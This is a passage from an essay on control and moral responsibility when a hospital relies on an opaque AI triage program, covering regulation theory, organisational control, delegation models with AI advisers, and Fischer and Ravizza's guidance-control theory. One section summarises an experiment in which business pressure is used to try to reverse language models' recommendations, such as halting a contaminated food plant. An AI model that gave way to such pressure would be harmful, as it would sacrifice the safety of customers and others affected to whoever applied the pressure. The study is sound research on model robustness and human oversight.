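*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) appears to make a much stronger claim. If the title is right, nobody can control a system's outcomes well without something like an understanding of its process, and owners largely cannot control an opaque system.

They consider a set *S* of events in the system, a set *R* of responses and a set *Z* of outcomes. Each combination of an event and a response leads to one outcome. A regulator may respond to the same event in different ways, each with some probability. Conant and Ashby define an optimal regulator as one that makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises their entropy,

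*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from *S* to *R*. In other words, it always responds to the same event in the same way.

All the responses that an optimal regulator gives to one event must lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that it responds to a power cut sometimes in a way that leads to a short delay and sometimes in a way that leads to a long one. If short delays are already more common overall, choosing the first response slightly more often would make the outcomes more predictable. If long delays are more common, the same is true of the second response. Either way, the regulator was not optimal. A designer can therefore keep one response to each event and drop the rest.

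Conant and Ashby's theorem shows only that the best regulator need not act at random. They call such a regulator a model because its responses are the system's events "as seen through a mapping". They concede that "model" and "isomorphism" have so many possible definitions that adjusting them could make almost any claim true. Others have since stated the result more strongly. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models*, for example, a good regulator must be or contain a model of the system.

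Critics reply that a mapping can be trivial. If the best policy is never to change the threshold, then a fixed threshold satisfies the theorem, but it would be odd to call it a model of an emergency department. John Wentworth made objections of this kind in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). To prove something closer to the slogan, he had to change the problem so that the regulator must store information before its task is revealed. Using low entropy as the measure of success is also odd, since a department in which every patient died would have an entropy of zero.

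The critics seem to be right. A manager with a complete list of what to do whenever the program misbehaves could be an optimal regulator without knowing why it misbehaves. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that controlling outcomes requires understanding the process. In practice, a manager without that understanding would have trouble writing the list, but Conant and Ashby's proof does not cover that difficulty.

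Conant and Ashby also point out that a regulator that reacts only to errors can never eliminate them, while one that detects their causes may be able to. A cow's brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat when its blood cools, but nerves in its skin also detect cold air, so its body can respond before its blood cools. A hospital that adjusts its threshold after reviewing deaths is reacting to errors. To do better, its staff would need some way to detect the causes of the program's errors before a patient is harmed.

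### Watching the work or measuring the result

Owners of organisations exercise most of their control through other people. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argues that a manager can monitor essentially two things: what people do and what results from it. Monitoring what people do is useful only if the manager knows how the work produces its result. Monitoring the result doesn't require that knowledge, but it does require a reliable measure.

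| | The manager can measure the result | The manager cannot measure the result |
|---|---|---|
| **The manager knows how the work produces it** | Apollo moon programme: either method | Tin-can plant: watch the work |
| **The manager does not know** | Fashion boutique: measure the result | Research laboratory: neither method |

If everyone in a tin-can plant follows the right steps and the machines run properly, a supervisor can be sure the cans are good without looking at them. Nobody can write rules that make someone a good fashion buyer, but a boutique's owner can measure each buyer's sales and profit margins, and how far the shop has to mark down the leftover dresses. In the Apollo programme, engineers could specify every step, and anyone could tell whether the capsule had come back. Hundreds of ground controllers still watched each step because a single failure would have been so serious.

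Ouchi also describes the parts division of a large company, where the number of people needed for control depended on the method. In purchasing, 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers, while the warehouses needed about 1,400 people, roughly 150 of them managers. The buyers asked several manufacturers for a price and compared their offers, so they did not have to judge how efficiently anyone made the parts. The warehouse foremen had no prices to compare and had to watch people work.

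Ouchi and Maguire studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that watching behaviour and measuring output were independent forms of control, so managers who did more of one did not necessarily do less of the other. Managers watched behaviour when they knew how the work should be done, and measured output when they needed evidence of performance that others would accept as legitimate. If that is right, detailed performance figures do not show that anyone is using them to steer the work.

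Neither method works in a research laboratory, because nobody knows what rules would lead to a discovery, and it may take fifty years to find out how much a discovery was worth. The remaining option is what Ouchi calls clan control. The organisation selects people who already have the right values, or spends years instilling them, and then largely trusts them. Ceremonies such as seminars and professional meetings remind people what they should be trying to achieve. Hospitals control doctors and nurses partly in this way. Because evaluation is slow and subtle, a clan can move far from its goals before anyone corrects it.

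The hospital cannot easily use either of the first two methods on the triage program. Its staff cannot follow how the program arrives at a score. They can count deaths, but they learn little from the count about whether a ranking was right, because the nurses treat the highest-ranked patients first. When one of those patients recovers, the staff cannot tell whether he could safely have waited. The hospital cannot use clan control either, because a program has no professional pride to appeal to. The closest thing it has to a professional upbringing is its training, which the vendor carried out.

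### Who decides when the boss knows less

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. It models what happens when the person with formal authority knows less than her adviser.

In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (her subordinate) can carry out one of several projects or none. At first the projects all look alike. One is best for the principal, one is best for the agent, and for each of them at least one would be a disaster. Both can make an effort to find out which is which. If the principal succeeds, she chooses the project she likes best. If she fails and the agent succeeds, he proposes the project he likes best and she accepts, because she expects to gain something from it and a blind choice of her own would be too dangerous. If neither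 succeeds, they do nothing. When the principal has formal authority, the payoffs to the principal and the agent are

*u*ₚ = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*ₚ(*E*)

*u*ₐ = *Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*ₐ(*e*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *E* is the probability that the principal becomes informed, and *e* is the probability that the agent does.
- *B* is the principal's profit from the project she likes best.
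- *b* is the agent's private benefit from the project he likes best, such as easier work or a better career.
- *α* is the fraction of *B* that the principal can expect from the agent's favourite project, and *β* is the fraction of *b* that the agent can expect from hers. Both are above 0 and at most 1, and they are higher the more closely the two people's interests agree.
- *g*ₚ(*E*) and *g*ₐ(*e*) are the costs of the effort that each puts into becoming informed.

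Suppose *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9. The principal makes her own choice in 20% of cases. In 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases, the agent is informed and she is not, so his proposal decides what happens. In the remaining 8%, neither is informed and nothing happens. She always has the right to overrule him, but in the 72% of cases where only he is informed, she has no good reason to use it.

If she gave the agent formal authority and both tried as hard as before, he would decide in 90% of cases and she would decide in 2%. So the right to decide affects only the 18% of cases in which both are informed. If *B* is 100 and *α* is 0.6, that right is worth 0.18 × 0.4 × 100 = 7.2 to her.

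In fact both the principal and the agent would change how hard they tried. When the principal has formal authority, the agent increases his effort until its marginal cost equals (1 − *E*)*b*, where *E* is the probability that she is informed and *b* is his benefit from his preferred project. The better informed she is, the more often she overrules him, and the less he gains by finding anything out. A principal who wants more real authority therefore has to work harder herself and accept less effort from the agent. This is why Aghion and Tirole think that an organisation can benefit from an overloaded principal, and why a principal may do well to give up formal authority over matters she knows little about.

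They list several other things that shift real authority to subordinates. One is urgency, since company directors who first see the annual report when it is finished have little choice but to approve it. Another is having several owners, because each gets only part of the benefit of intervening, as with the scattered shareholders Berle and Means described. A principal may also let the agent act without approval but keep the power to stop him later, as legislators can impeach a president. She will then step in only when the harm outweighs the trouble of stopping him.

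The triage nurse and her managers are in much the same position as the principal. They may overrule any ranking, but they will rarely do so when the waiting room is full and the program seems to have better information than they do. The model assumes that an uninformed agent prefers to admit it, because he too would suffer from a disaster. This assumption fits the triage program badly, because the program does not suffer from a disaster and, unless its designers have built in some warning, produces a ranking even when its data are poor. The nurse may then accept a ranking when neither she nor the program has any real information, a case the model does not include.

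### When the adviser is a machine

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts this model to a principal who has both a human agent and an AI system. The AI system identifies the principal's favourite project with probability *E*, without effort. The human agent has to make an effort to learn anything and has his own interests. The principal decides in advance which one has the final say.

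The human increases his effort until its marginal cost equals (1 − *E*)*b* if the AI system has the final say, or (1 − *βE*)*b* if he does. The second value is at least as large as the first, so he tries at least as hard when the decision is his. In both cases he tries less hard as the AI system improves, and Athey and colleagues compare him to a driver who falls asleep at the wheel.

A more reliable system can leave the principal worse off. In one of the paper's cases, *b* is 1 and the human's effort costs him *e*²/2. Suppose *B* is 100 and *α* is 0.9. With no AI system, the human always finds his favourite project, and the principal gets 90. With a system that has the final say and finds the best project 80% of the time, the human finds his favourite only 20% of the time, and the principal gets 80 + (0.2 × 0.2 × 90) = 83.6. The system has to succeed more than about 89% of the time for her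 to do better than without it. If the human has the final say, the threshold is 90%.

Athey and colleagues conclude that a principal may prefer a worse system to a better one. She might choose a less reliable system so that the human stays alert, or one with a bias the human dislikes, because he will then work harder to avoid having to accept its recommendations. If the system is nearly perfect, she would do best to let it decide and stop relying on the human. These results come from a simple model, and Athey and colleagues do not test them on real organisations.

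Later models focus on people who are supposed to check a machine's work. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), the human makes the final decision, but forming an independent view takes effort. A nurse who would be right 90% of the time on her own may sensibly accept advice that is right 85% of the time if five more correct decisions in every hundred are not worth the effort to her. To counter this, the paper proposes a bonus for independent decisions.

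If people working with a machine are paid only for the observed accuracy of the final output, the cost of keeping them attentive grows without limit as the machine improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves this, building on work by Bastani and Cachon. Suppose a checker gets a bonus for each correct result. Her effort makes a difference only when the machine has made a mistake. If the machine's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the bonus has to be ten times as large to make the same effort worthwhile. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that workers may misjudge how capable the machine is, which also affects their effort.

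A hospital can also lose the practical ability to take a task back. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes how this happens in public administration. Once a machine has replaced human experts, an agency still has the formal right to end the arrangement, but it may no longer have anyone who can do the work, and it has already spent the money. Outside vendors and standardised tools limit its choices further.

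All of Athey and colleagues' results assume that an AI system with good information will recommend what the principal wants, apart from any bias she tolerates. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) questions this assumption for commercial systems. A vendor trains a language model to favour certain values, such as safety and honesty. An organisation using the model can write instructions and design procedures around it, but usually cannot change that training. Park calls this stacked delegation, because the organisation hands its judgement to a system whose limits the vendor has set.

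Park gave four language models 20 business dilemmas with two options each. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the model has to recommend either continuing or halting production. Park asked each question 50 times in neutral terms and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: a financial crisis, shareholder demands and competition. Park tested whether pressure could reverse a recommendation that the model had initially favoured, such as halting production.

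| Model | Cases in which pressure reversed the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before the vendor's final training | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after it | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 |

The comparison between the two versions of Llama is the most informative, because they differ only in the later training. That training also changed whose interests the model put first. When Park asked the models to rank five groups with a stake in a decision, the earlier version ranked shareholders first 69% of the time, and the later version did so 28% of the time. The share of rankings that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%.

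Park concludes that better instructions cannot solve the problem, but the experiment does not establish this. The pressure consisted of brief statements, such as a warning that bankruptcy was likely within months, and a real organisation could write pages of instructions. The models were also small, and newer models may respond differently. The results do support a narrower conclusion, that an organisation can control everything it feeds into a model and still fail to change the recommendation. That may be desirable at a food plant with rising contamination. But the vendor determined the outcome, and the managers who sign off on the recommendation may not know that.

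### What the models take for granted

In each of these models, the goal is already set. Kalman's engineer has a target state, Ouchi's manager has the organisation's objectives, and Aghion and Tirole's principal has the profit *B*. Control means achieving that goal, whether or not the goal is good. A thermostat controls the temperature of a hospital ward in this sense, but nobody would blame it if a patient got cold.

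Responsibility also requires moral control, the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The payoff functions do not include it. An agent with *e* = 0.9 would decide 72% of the cases whether it was an experienced nurse who understands why a patient's pain matters or a program that has learned which patients tend to die.

The measure also leaves out why someone lacks control. One manager might know enough to judge the ranking in only one case out of five because she is in charge of three hundred patients. Another might know as little because she never opens the reports on her desk. *E* is 0.2 for both, and the program's ranking decides as many cases for one as for the other, but a bereaved family would have far better grounds for blaming the second manager.

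## Guidance control: when a decision comes from the agent's own mechanism

Engineers and economists measure control by what someone can bring about, while philosophers who study responsibility have more often asked how an act came about. The best-known answer is in Fischer and Ravizza's *Responsibility and Control* (1998). On their theory, responsibility requires guidance control. A person has guidance control over an action if and only if the action comes from the person's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is a way of coming to act, such as deliberating, following a habit or obeying a hypnotist.

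### Responsibility without alternatives

Philosophers long assumed that people are responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. If it is true, perhaps nobody could ever have done otherwise, and under this assumption nobody would be responsible for anything.

Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In a typical version of his example, a neuroscientist called Black wants Jones to rob a bank and has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones showed any sign of deciding against the robbery, the device would make him decide to go ahead. Jones decides to rob the bank for his own reasons, and the device never intervenes. He seems fully responsible, although he could not have decided otherwise.

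John Locke had already described a man who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Fischer (2010) points out in *Precis of My Way* that Locke's man still had some alternatives, because he could have decided to leave and tried the door. Frankfurt's device is meant to remove these alternatives too.

Some critics answer that Jones still has one alternative, since he could have shown the sign that triggers the device. Fischer calls this a mere flicker of freedom. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) imagines someone who has no alternatives and supposes that the person is not responsible for that reason. He then adds that the person could have blushed involuntarily, which would have caused a neurosurgeon to step in. It is hard to believe that the possibility of a blush could make the person responsible.

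Robert Kane and David Widerker raised a more serious objection. If the sign guarantees what Jones would have decided, the example seems to assume determinism, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that Jones is responsible. If it does not, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Fischer has defended both kinds of example but does not claim to have a decisive argument. In another defence of them, he addresses the worry that the principle is deeply ingrained in common sense and criminal law.

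Fischer and Ravizza give the example of Sally, who is driving a driving-school car with dual controls. She wants to turn right, steers right, and the car goes right. Her instructor does nothing, but if she had begun to steer any other way, he would have taken over and made the car go right. Sally therefore lacks regulative control, the power to determine which of two or more alternatives happens. She still has guidance control, because the car goes right as a result of her own decision and steering. If a sneeze had made her turn the wheel, she would have caused the car to go right without guiding it.

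### The instructor who does not intervene

The instructor could have sent the car in either direction, so he has regulative control over where it goes. But the decision to turn came from Sally's deliberation, not his, even though he could have stopped her. Owners are often in the same position. For example, a hospital manager who can reorder the waiting list but leaves it alone has power over the order but did not decide it.

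The instructor may still be responsible for failing to act. Suppose he sees a cyclist on Sally's right and lets her turn anyway, to teach her a lesson. Whether he is responsible for failing to prevent the collision depends partly on what would have happened if he had used his brake. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, discusses several such cases. In one, John sees a child struggling in the sea and cannot be bothered to help. He doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John may be responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child.

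In another case, from Alison McIntyre, a forest ranger decides not to light a backfire that would stop a forest fire. If the ranger's matches are wet, the case is like John's. Suppose instead that the matches are dry, but a neurologist is watching the ranger's brain and would have blocked any decision to use them. The ranger now seems responsible for failing to stop the fire, even though stopping it was just as impossible.

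To explain the difference, Fischer and Ravizza distinguish an inner path, which runs from deliberation to a bodily movement, from an outer path, which runs from that movement to the event in the world. They hold the actual inner path fixed, so they ignore the neurologist, who never intervened. They then ask whether a different movement would have led to a different outcome. Striking matches would have stopped the fire if the matches were dry, but not if they were wet.

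By this test, the instructor is responsible for failing to stop the car if his brake worked. If the brake cable snapped without his knowledge, he is responsible only for not trying to stop the car. Similarly, a manager whose override button is not connected to anything has no control over the outcome, even if she believes the button works.

The test is harder to apply when another person controls the obstacle. Suppose the sharks are in a pen, and someone will release them only if John enters the water. Fischer and Ravizza think John is then responsible for failing to save the child, because they ignore the release just as they ignored the neurologist. Carl Ginet sees no difference between free sharks and penned ones. Fischer replies that anyone who holds the ranger responsible despite the neurologist should, to be consistent, hold John responsible too. Ginet's view has some appeal, since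 John could not have saved the child in either case. The dispute would matter for a manager who had a working override that the vendor would have reversed at once.

### When a mechanism responds to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, from reactivity, the capacity to act on them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the definitions. A mechanism is regularly receptive to reasons if it meets two conditions:

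- There are possible scenarios in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason.
- These scenarios form an understandable pattern.

A mechanism is weakly reactive if, in at least one such scenario, the agent also does otherwise for that reason. A mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive if it is at least regularly receptive and at least weakly reactive, and some of the reasons the agent can recognise are moral ones. A clever animal that responded to threats and rewards but could not recognise a moral reason would fail the last condition.

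Suppose a triage nurse is chatting to a friend on the phone and ignores a patient who says his pain is getting worse. Another nurse ignores the same complaint because a disorder she did nothing to cause gives her an irresistible urge to stay at her desk.

| What the patient does | Nurse on the phone | Nurse with the urge |
|---|---|---|
| Says his pain is worse | Sees she should go, but stays | Sees she should go, but stays |
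| Turns grey | Sees she should go, but stays | Sees she should go, but stays |
| Collapses | Sees she should go, and goes | Sees she should go, but stays |

The nurse on the phone passes the test. She recognises the reasons in a way that makes sense, and she would have acted if the patient had collapsed. This shows that her deliberation could respond to reasons when she ignored the patient's complaint. The nurse with the urge recognises the same reasons but fails the test, because no reason would have got her to leave the desk.

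A mechanism can also fail for lack of receptivity. Todd and Tognazzini imagine someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. If the ticket had been $5 million, she would have seen sufficient reason not to buy it. But if she would not have seen this at $6 million, and could not explain why, her pattern of recognizing reasons is not understandable, and her mechanism is not receptive enough.

Jones, the bank robber, passes this test because his ordinary deliberation would have led him to call off the robbery if he had learned that the bank was full of police. The scenarios where Black's device takes over do not count, because the decision then comes from a different mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza can therefore say that his decision was responsive to reasons although he had no alternative to it.

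Critics object that a single scenario is enough to meet the requirement of weak reactivity. Alfred Mele describes Fred, an agoraphobic who has not left his house for ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. Fred would leave the house if it were on fire, so he meets the requirement and counts as responsible for staying at home, which seems harsh.

Fischer and Ravizza (2000) answer in *Replies* that someone can be responsible for an act without being blameworthy for it. They would not blame Fred, but they want to distinguish him from people whose urges are irresistible. They also believe that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any. This is hard to accept in Fred's case, because the fact that a fire would drive him out is poor evidence that he could have gone out for a wedding. Fischer later said he was open to a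 stronger requirement, under which a response to an extreme incentive might not be enough, but he did not say how strong it should be.

Todd and Tognazzini's own objection is about receptivity. Suppose Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but not yours. It seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. Yet if the pattern of reasons he recognises is understandable, he passes the receptivity test and is responsible. If his failure to recognise your pain as a reason makes the pattern not understandable, he is also not responsible for slapping Jessica, whose pain he does recognise as a reason, and that seems wrong too.

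One possible repair is to say that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise all reasons of that type. Tony could then see that your pain matters because he can see that Jessica's does. But as Randolph Clarke pointed out, Tony might be blind to every reason of one type, and the only reason against what he does might be of that type. Todd and Tognazzini therefore prefer to require that there be a scenario in which the same mechanism operates and the agent recognises the reason that was actually present. On this version, good judgement in general does not make someone responsible if they could not have recognised the reason that mattered on the occasion.

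### Making a mechanism one's own

A person could respond well to reasons only because someone had secretly tampered with their brain. Fischer and Ravizza therefore add the requirement of mechanism ownership. People make a kind of mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which they do by coming to see themselves in a certain way:

- They see that their choices and actions have effects in the world.
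- They accept that they are fair targets of other people's reactions, such as gratitude and resentment, because of how they act in certain contexts.
- They base both of these views on evidence in an appropriate way.

Most people acquire these views gradually through their moral education as children. Once they have taken responsibility for ordinary deliberation, they own that mechanism whenever they deliberate, so they do not have to take responsibility again for each decision.

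In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She knows the method is random and chooses it anyway, so she must accept that others will hold her to account for the result.

Fischer connects ownership with the value of acting freely, which he thinks lies in self-expression. He compares acting freely to writing a sentence in the story of one's life. In Sally's case, the value cannot lie in making a difference, because she could not have changed where the car went.

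The requirement that people see themselves as fair targets makes responsibility depend on a belief about oneself, which Andrew Eshleman objected to in *Being Is Not Believing* (2001). Mele gives the example of Phil, a philosopher who has become convinced that nobody is morally responsible for anything. Phil still cares about other people and acts accordingly, but he does not think he is a fair target of resentment, so the theory implies that he is not responsible for what he does. By the same reasoning, a hospital manager could escape responsibility by sincerely believing that nobody who relies on software deserves blame.

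At first Fischer and Ravizza accepted this result for Phil. They compared him to a sailor who knows that his rudder is broken and so becomes passive about where his boat goes. The comparison is weak because Phil's choices do make a difference and he knows it. In 2006 Fischer said he was willing to drop the requirement that people see themselves as fair targets, and noted that this would also answer Eshleman. The theory would still require people to see, on good evidence, that their choices affect the world. The manager meets that requirement, so her opinion about blame would no longer protect her.

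### Why the theory needs a history

Fischer and Ravizza hold that two people could respond to reasons in the same way now, yet only one of them be responsible. In one of their examples, Mary has always supported a woman's right to choose abortion. Without her knowledge, a surgeon implants new preferences that make her strongly opposed to abortion. These preferences are responsive to reasons, since she would support abortion again if she recognised good reason to. Fischer and Ravizza think she is not responsible for acting on them, at least at first, because she has not taken responsibility for the mechanism that produces her choices. She might do so later, for instance if she found out about the surgery and accepted the result. Someone who had come to oppose abortion through her own reflection would be responsible from the start.

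The surgeon could also implant the belief that Mary is responsible for what she now does. This would not make the mechanism her own, because the belief would not rest on evidence in the appropriate way.

Fischer and Ravizza also appeal to cases of drunkenness. Two people may be equally unable to respond to reasons, one because he chose to drink and the other because someone spiked his lemonade. Only the one who chose to drink seems responsible for what he then does, since we can trace his condition back to that choice.

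Michael Bratman replied that such cases show only that history matters when someone cannot respond to reasons, and that it may not matter when someone can. If a surgeon secretly gave a patient desires that were highly responsive to reasons, she would wrong the patient but might also create a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza concede that the drunkenness cases are not decisive, though they think it would be odd for history to matter in some cases and not in others. Their argument rests mainly on the intuition about patients like Mary, and they admit that intuitions about manipulation can change with how the story is told.

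### What counts as the same mechanism

Bratman also asked how to tell one mechanism from another. Mary deliberates after the surgery as she did before it, and she took responsibility for her deliberation long ago. To deny that she owns the mechanism, Fischer and Ravizza have to say that deliberating with implanted preferences is a different kind of mechanism from ordinary deliberation. They admit that they have no worked-out theory for telling mechanisms apart. Instead, they rely on judgements that seem natural and ask readers to check whether they have applied them consistently.

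Much of the theory depends on these judgements. Jones passes the test only if his deliberation and Black's device are different mechanisms. If the fire would make Fred panic, someone could argue that a different mechanism would get him out of the house. The fire scenario would then not count, and Mele's objection would lose its force.

Ginet suggested dropping mechanisms and asking whether the agent, as he actually was, would have responded to reasons. On this proposal we can ignore Black's device because it never changed Jones. Fischer found the idea attractive but suspected that the difficulty would return, because we would still have to say which changes would make Jones no longer "the agent as he actually was". In *Causation and Free Will* (2016), Carolina Sartorio also tries to do without mechanisms, by looking only at the actual causes of an act. On her view these can include the absence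 of certain reasons. For example, the nurse stays on the phone partly because nobody has collapsed, so that absence is one of the actual causes of her staying.

### Manipulated agents

Derk Pereboom argues that if determinism is true, nobody is responsible in the sense required to deserve blame. His four-case argument concerns Professor Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons. In each case Plum meets the conditions for responsibility proposed by Fischer and Ravizza and by others who think responsibility is compatible with determinism.

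1. Neuroscientists intervene directly in Plum's brain and cause him to reason selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason in this way.
3. His family and community trained him rigorously to reason in this way.
4. He grew up in an ordinary way in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the case of direct intervention, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. If so, Plum is not responsible in the ordinary deterministic case either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

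Some philosophers, including Michael McKenna, give a hard-line reply, denying that Pereboom has shown that manipulated Plum is not responsible. Others, including Demetriou (2010) in *The Soft-Line Solution to Pereboom's Four-Case Argument*, give a soft-line reply, arguing that the manipulation deprives Plum of something an ordinary person has. In the early version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes, the neuroscientists cause Plum's every decision from moment to moment. Critics can say that Plum is then a puppet rather than an agent.

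In a later version, the neuroscientists only press a button just before Plum starts to think about his situation. This makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, and he does the rest himself. Buckareff argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that even this manipulation changes which causal process takes place, and that because the process runs through the neuroscientists' intentional acts, it is not an exercise of Plum's own agency. Any reply of this kind has to explain why ordinary persuasion is different, since a friend who talks someone into something also affects their decision through intentional acts.

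The natural soft-line reply for Fischer and Ravizza is that Plum does not own the manipulated mechanism. Pereboom denies that this reply works against the later version of his case. Hunger or bad news can also make someone's reasoning more selfish for a while, and few people would say that the reasoning then belongs to a new mechanism. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how well Fischer and Ravizza can tell mechanisms apart.

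Mele's own manipulation argument, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), avoids that issue. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state and laws of her deterministic universe, and she creates a fertilised egg that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Nobody interferes with Ernie after that. He grows up normally, learns to deliberate and takes responsibility for his deliberation like anyone else. If he is still not responsible for bringing the event about, it is hard to see how anyone in a deterministic world could be responsible for anything. Mele does not commit to that conclusion.

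Fischer accepts that Ernie is responsible. Ordinary parents in the same universe could have conceived an identical child without any plan, and that child would have made the same decision in the same way. Diana's intention thirty years earlier does not change how Ernie decides. If Fischer is right, a maker can plan and bring about a person's decision without making it any less that person's own. Diana may also be to blame for her own actions.

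### From a person to a device

Fischer and Ravizza's theory is mainly about processes inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who adapt it to machines, try to extend it by appealing to the view that a person's mind can include things outside the body. Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended this view in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record what he needs to remember. They argue that a museum's address in the notebook is among Otto's beliefs, just as if he had memorised it. The notebook is always with him and easy to consult, he trusts its contents without question, and he wrote the address down because he had accepted it.

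These conditions don't include legal ownership, so the notebook could be part of Otto's mind even if he had borrowed it. If the hospital's triage program is part of anyone's mind, it is more likely to be part of the mind of the nurse, who consults it throughout her shift, than of the managers, who arranged the licence and may never look at a ranking. Even for the nurse the comparison is doubtful, because she has never considered the grounds on which the program ranks her patients, whereas Otto had accepted each entry before he wrote it down.

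Even if the program were part of someone's mind, the combined process of person and program would still have to be responsive to reasons, including moral ones. If Todd and Tognazzini are right, it would also have to be able to recognize the reason that was present on the occasion. A program with no field for skin colour cannot register that a patient has turned grey. The nurse and the program together can register this if she still looks at her patients and changes the order in response to what she sees, but not if she has come to follow the list regardless.

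That person would also have to take responsibility for the combined process on the basis of evidence. An opaque program does not automatically prevent this, because Fischer and Ravizza do not require people to know everything about how their mechanisms work. Few people know how their own brains produce a decision. A hidden change is more of a problem, because if the vendor secretly made the program count poverty against patients, the nurse would be in a position like Mary's after the surgery. She could accept or reject the change if the vendor announced it. Someone would also have to decide whether the updated program was still the same kind of mechanism, and the theory has no general method for deciding that.

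The theory can apply to devices more simply, without requiring extended minds. The managers decide through their own deliberation to rely on the program, as someone might decide to toss a coin. The program lies on the outer path between their decision and the patient's long wait, as the steering does between Sally's hands and the car's turn. The managers can have guidance control over their decision, and over consequences that would have been different if they had acted differently. On this approach, they do not need to own the calculation that put the patient near the bottom of the list, because it was not part of their mechanism.

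## Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice

The hospital's managers had guidance control when they decided to rely on the triage program. By the evening of the patient's death, they may have had no control over the ranking and no idea that anything was wrong with it. They could still be responsible for the death, because people are sometimes responsible for what happens after they lose control if their own earlier choice caused the loss. Tracing means basing responsibility for a later outcome on an earlier act that the person controlled.

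### The drunk driver

Fischer and Ravizza describe Max, who drinks until he hardly notices his surroundings, tries to drive home and kills a child at a crossing. By then he cannot respond to reasons, so he lacks guidance control over his driving, yet he still seems to blame. Their explanation links an earlier time, T1, with a later one, T2. Max is responsible for what he does at T2 if two things were true at T1:

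- He acted from a reasons-responsive mechanism, as he did when he ordered the drinks.
- He could reasonably be expected to know that acting in this way would, or might, lead him to act later from a mechanism that does not respond to reasons.

As worded, the principle requires Max to foresee only that he might lose control. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, also require the driver to have known that getting drunk might well lead to his driving home and running someone over, which they think everyone knows or should know. Agule (2016), in *Resisting Tracing’s Siren Song*, notes that a drinker who can foresee being unfit to drive may not foresee that he will try to drive anyway.

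Courts reason in a similar way. Agule cites the case of a hit-and-run driver in Minnesota who said his prescribed medicine had incapacitated him. The state's supreme court ruled that he could be excused if the medicine had made him temporarily insane and he neither knew nor had good reason to know that it would. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* likewise treats a driver as blameless when a wheel comes off her car, if she has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault.

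Responsibility for the earlier act is separate from responsibility for the later outcome. Suppose a friend of Max's drinks just as much, drives home along the same road and meets nobody. Both men are responsible for getting drunk, but only Max can be responsible for a death. Even if Max could not have foreseen the death, he might still be to blame for the drinking.

Real drunk drivers are a poor guide to Max's case. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak points out that drink often impairs people's ability to reason but rarely destroys it. Most drunk drivers can therefore be at least partly responsible for their driving even if we don't trace that responsibility back to an earlier choice.

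### Jeff the Jerk

Vargas (2005) argues in *The Trouble with Tracing* that many cases that seem to need tracing fail its knowledge requirement. His best-known example is Jeff, a middle-aged manager who has to tell long-serving employees they have been laid off. Jeff is a jerk, and he tells them rudely, with no thought for their feelings.

He became a jerk on purpose. At fifteen he concluded that the boys who did well with girls were jerks, so he set out to copy them, even though he worried that his friends would laugh at him. Within a school year he no longer had to pretend. He had no reason at that age to think about how he would one day lay people off.

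Vargas thinks that Jeff is responsible for how he treats the employees, that he lacks the necessary control when he does it, and that he could not have foreseen it at any suitable earlier time. Tracing cannot accommodate all three claims. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, revise what responsibility requires people to know, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

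Fischer and Tognazzini doubt that Jeff has lost control, since we normally assume that even a thorough jerk can rise above it. But they grant the point for the sake of argument and ask what exactly Jeff had to foresee. They consider three descriptions of the outcome:

- Jeff fires these particular employees on this day in this manner.
- Jeff fires some employees, at some company, in a despicable manner because of his jerky character.
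- Jeff treats some people poorly because of his jerky character.

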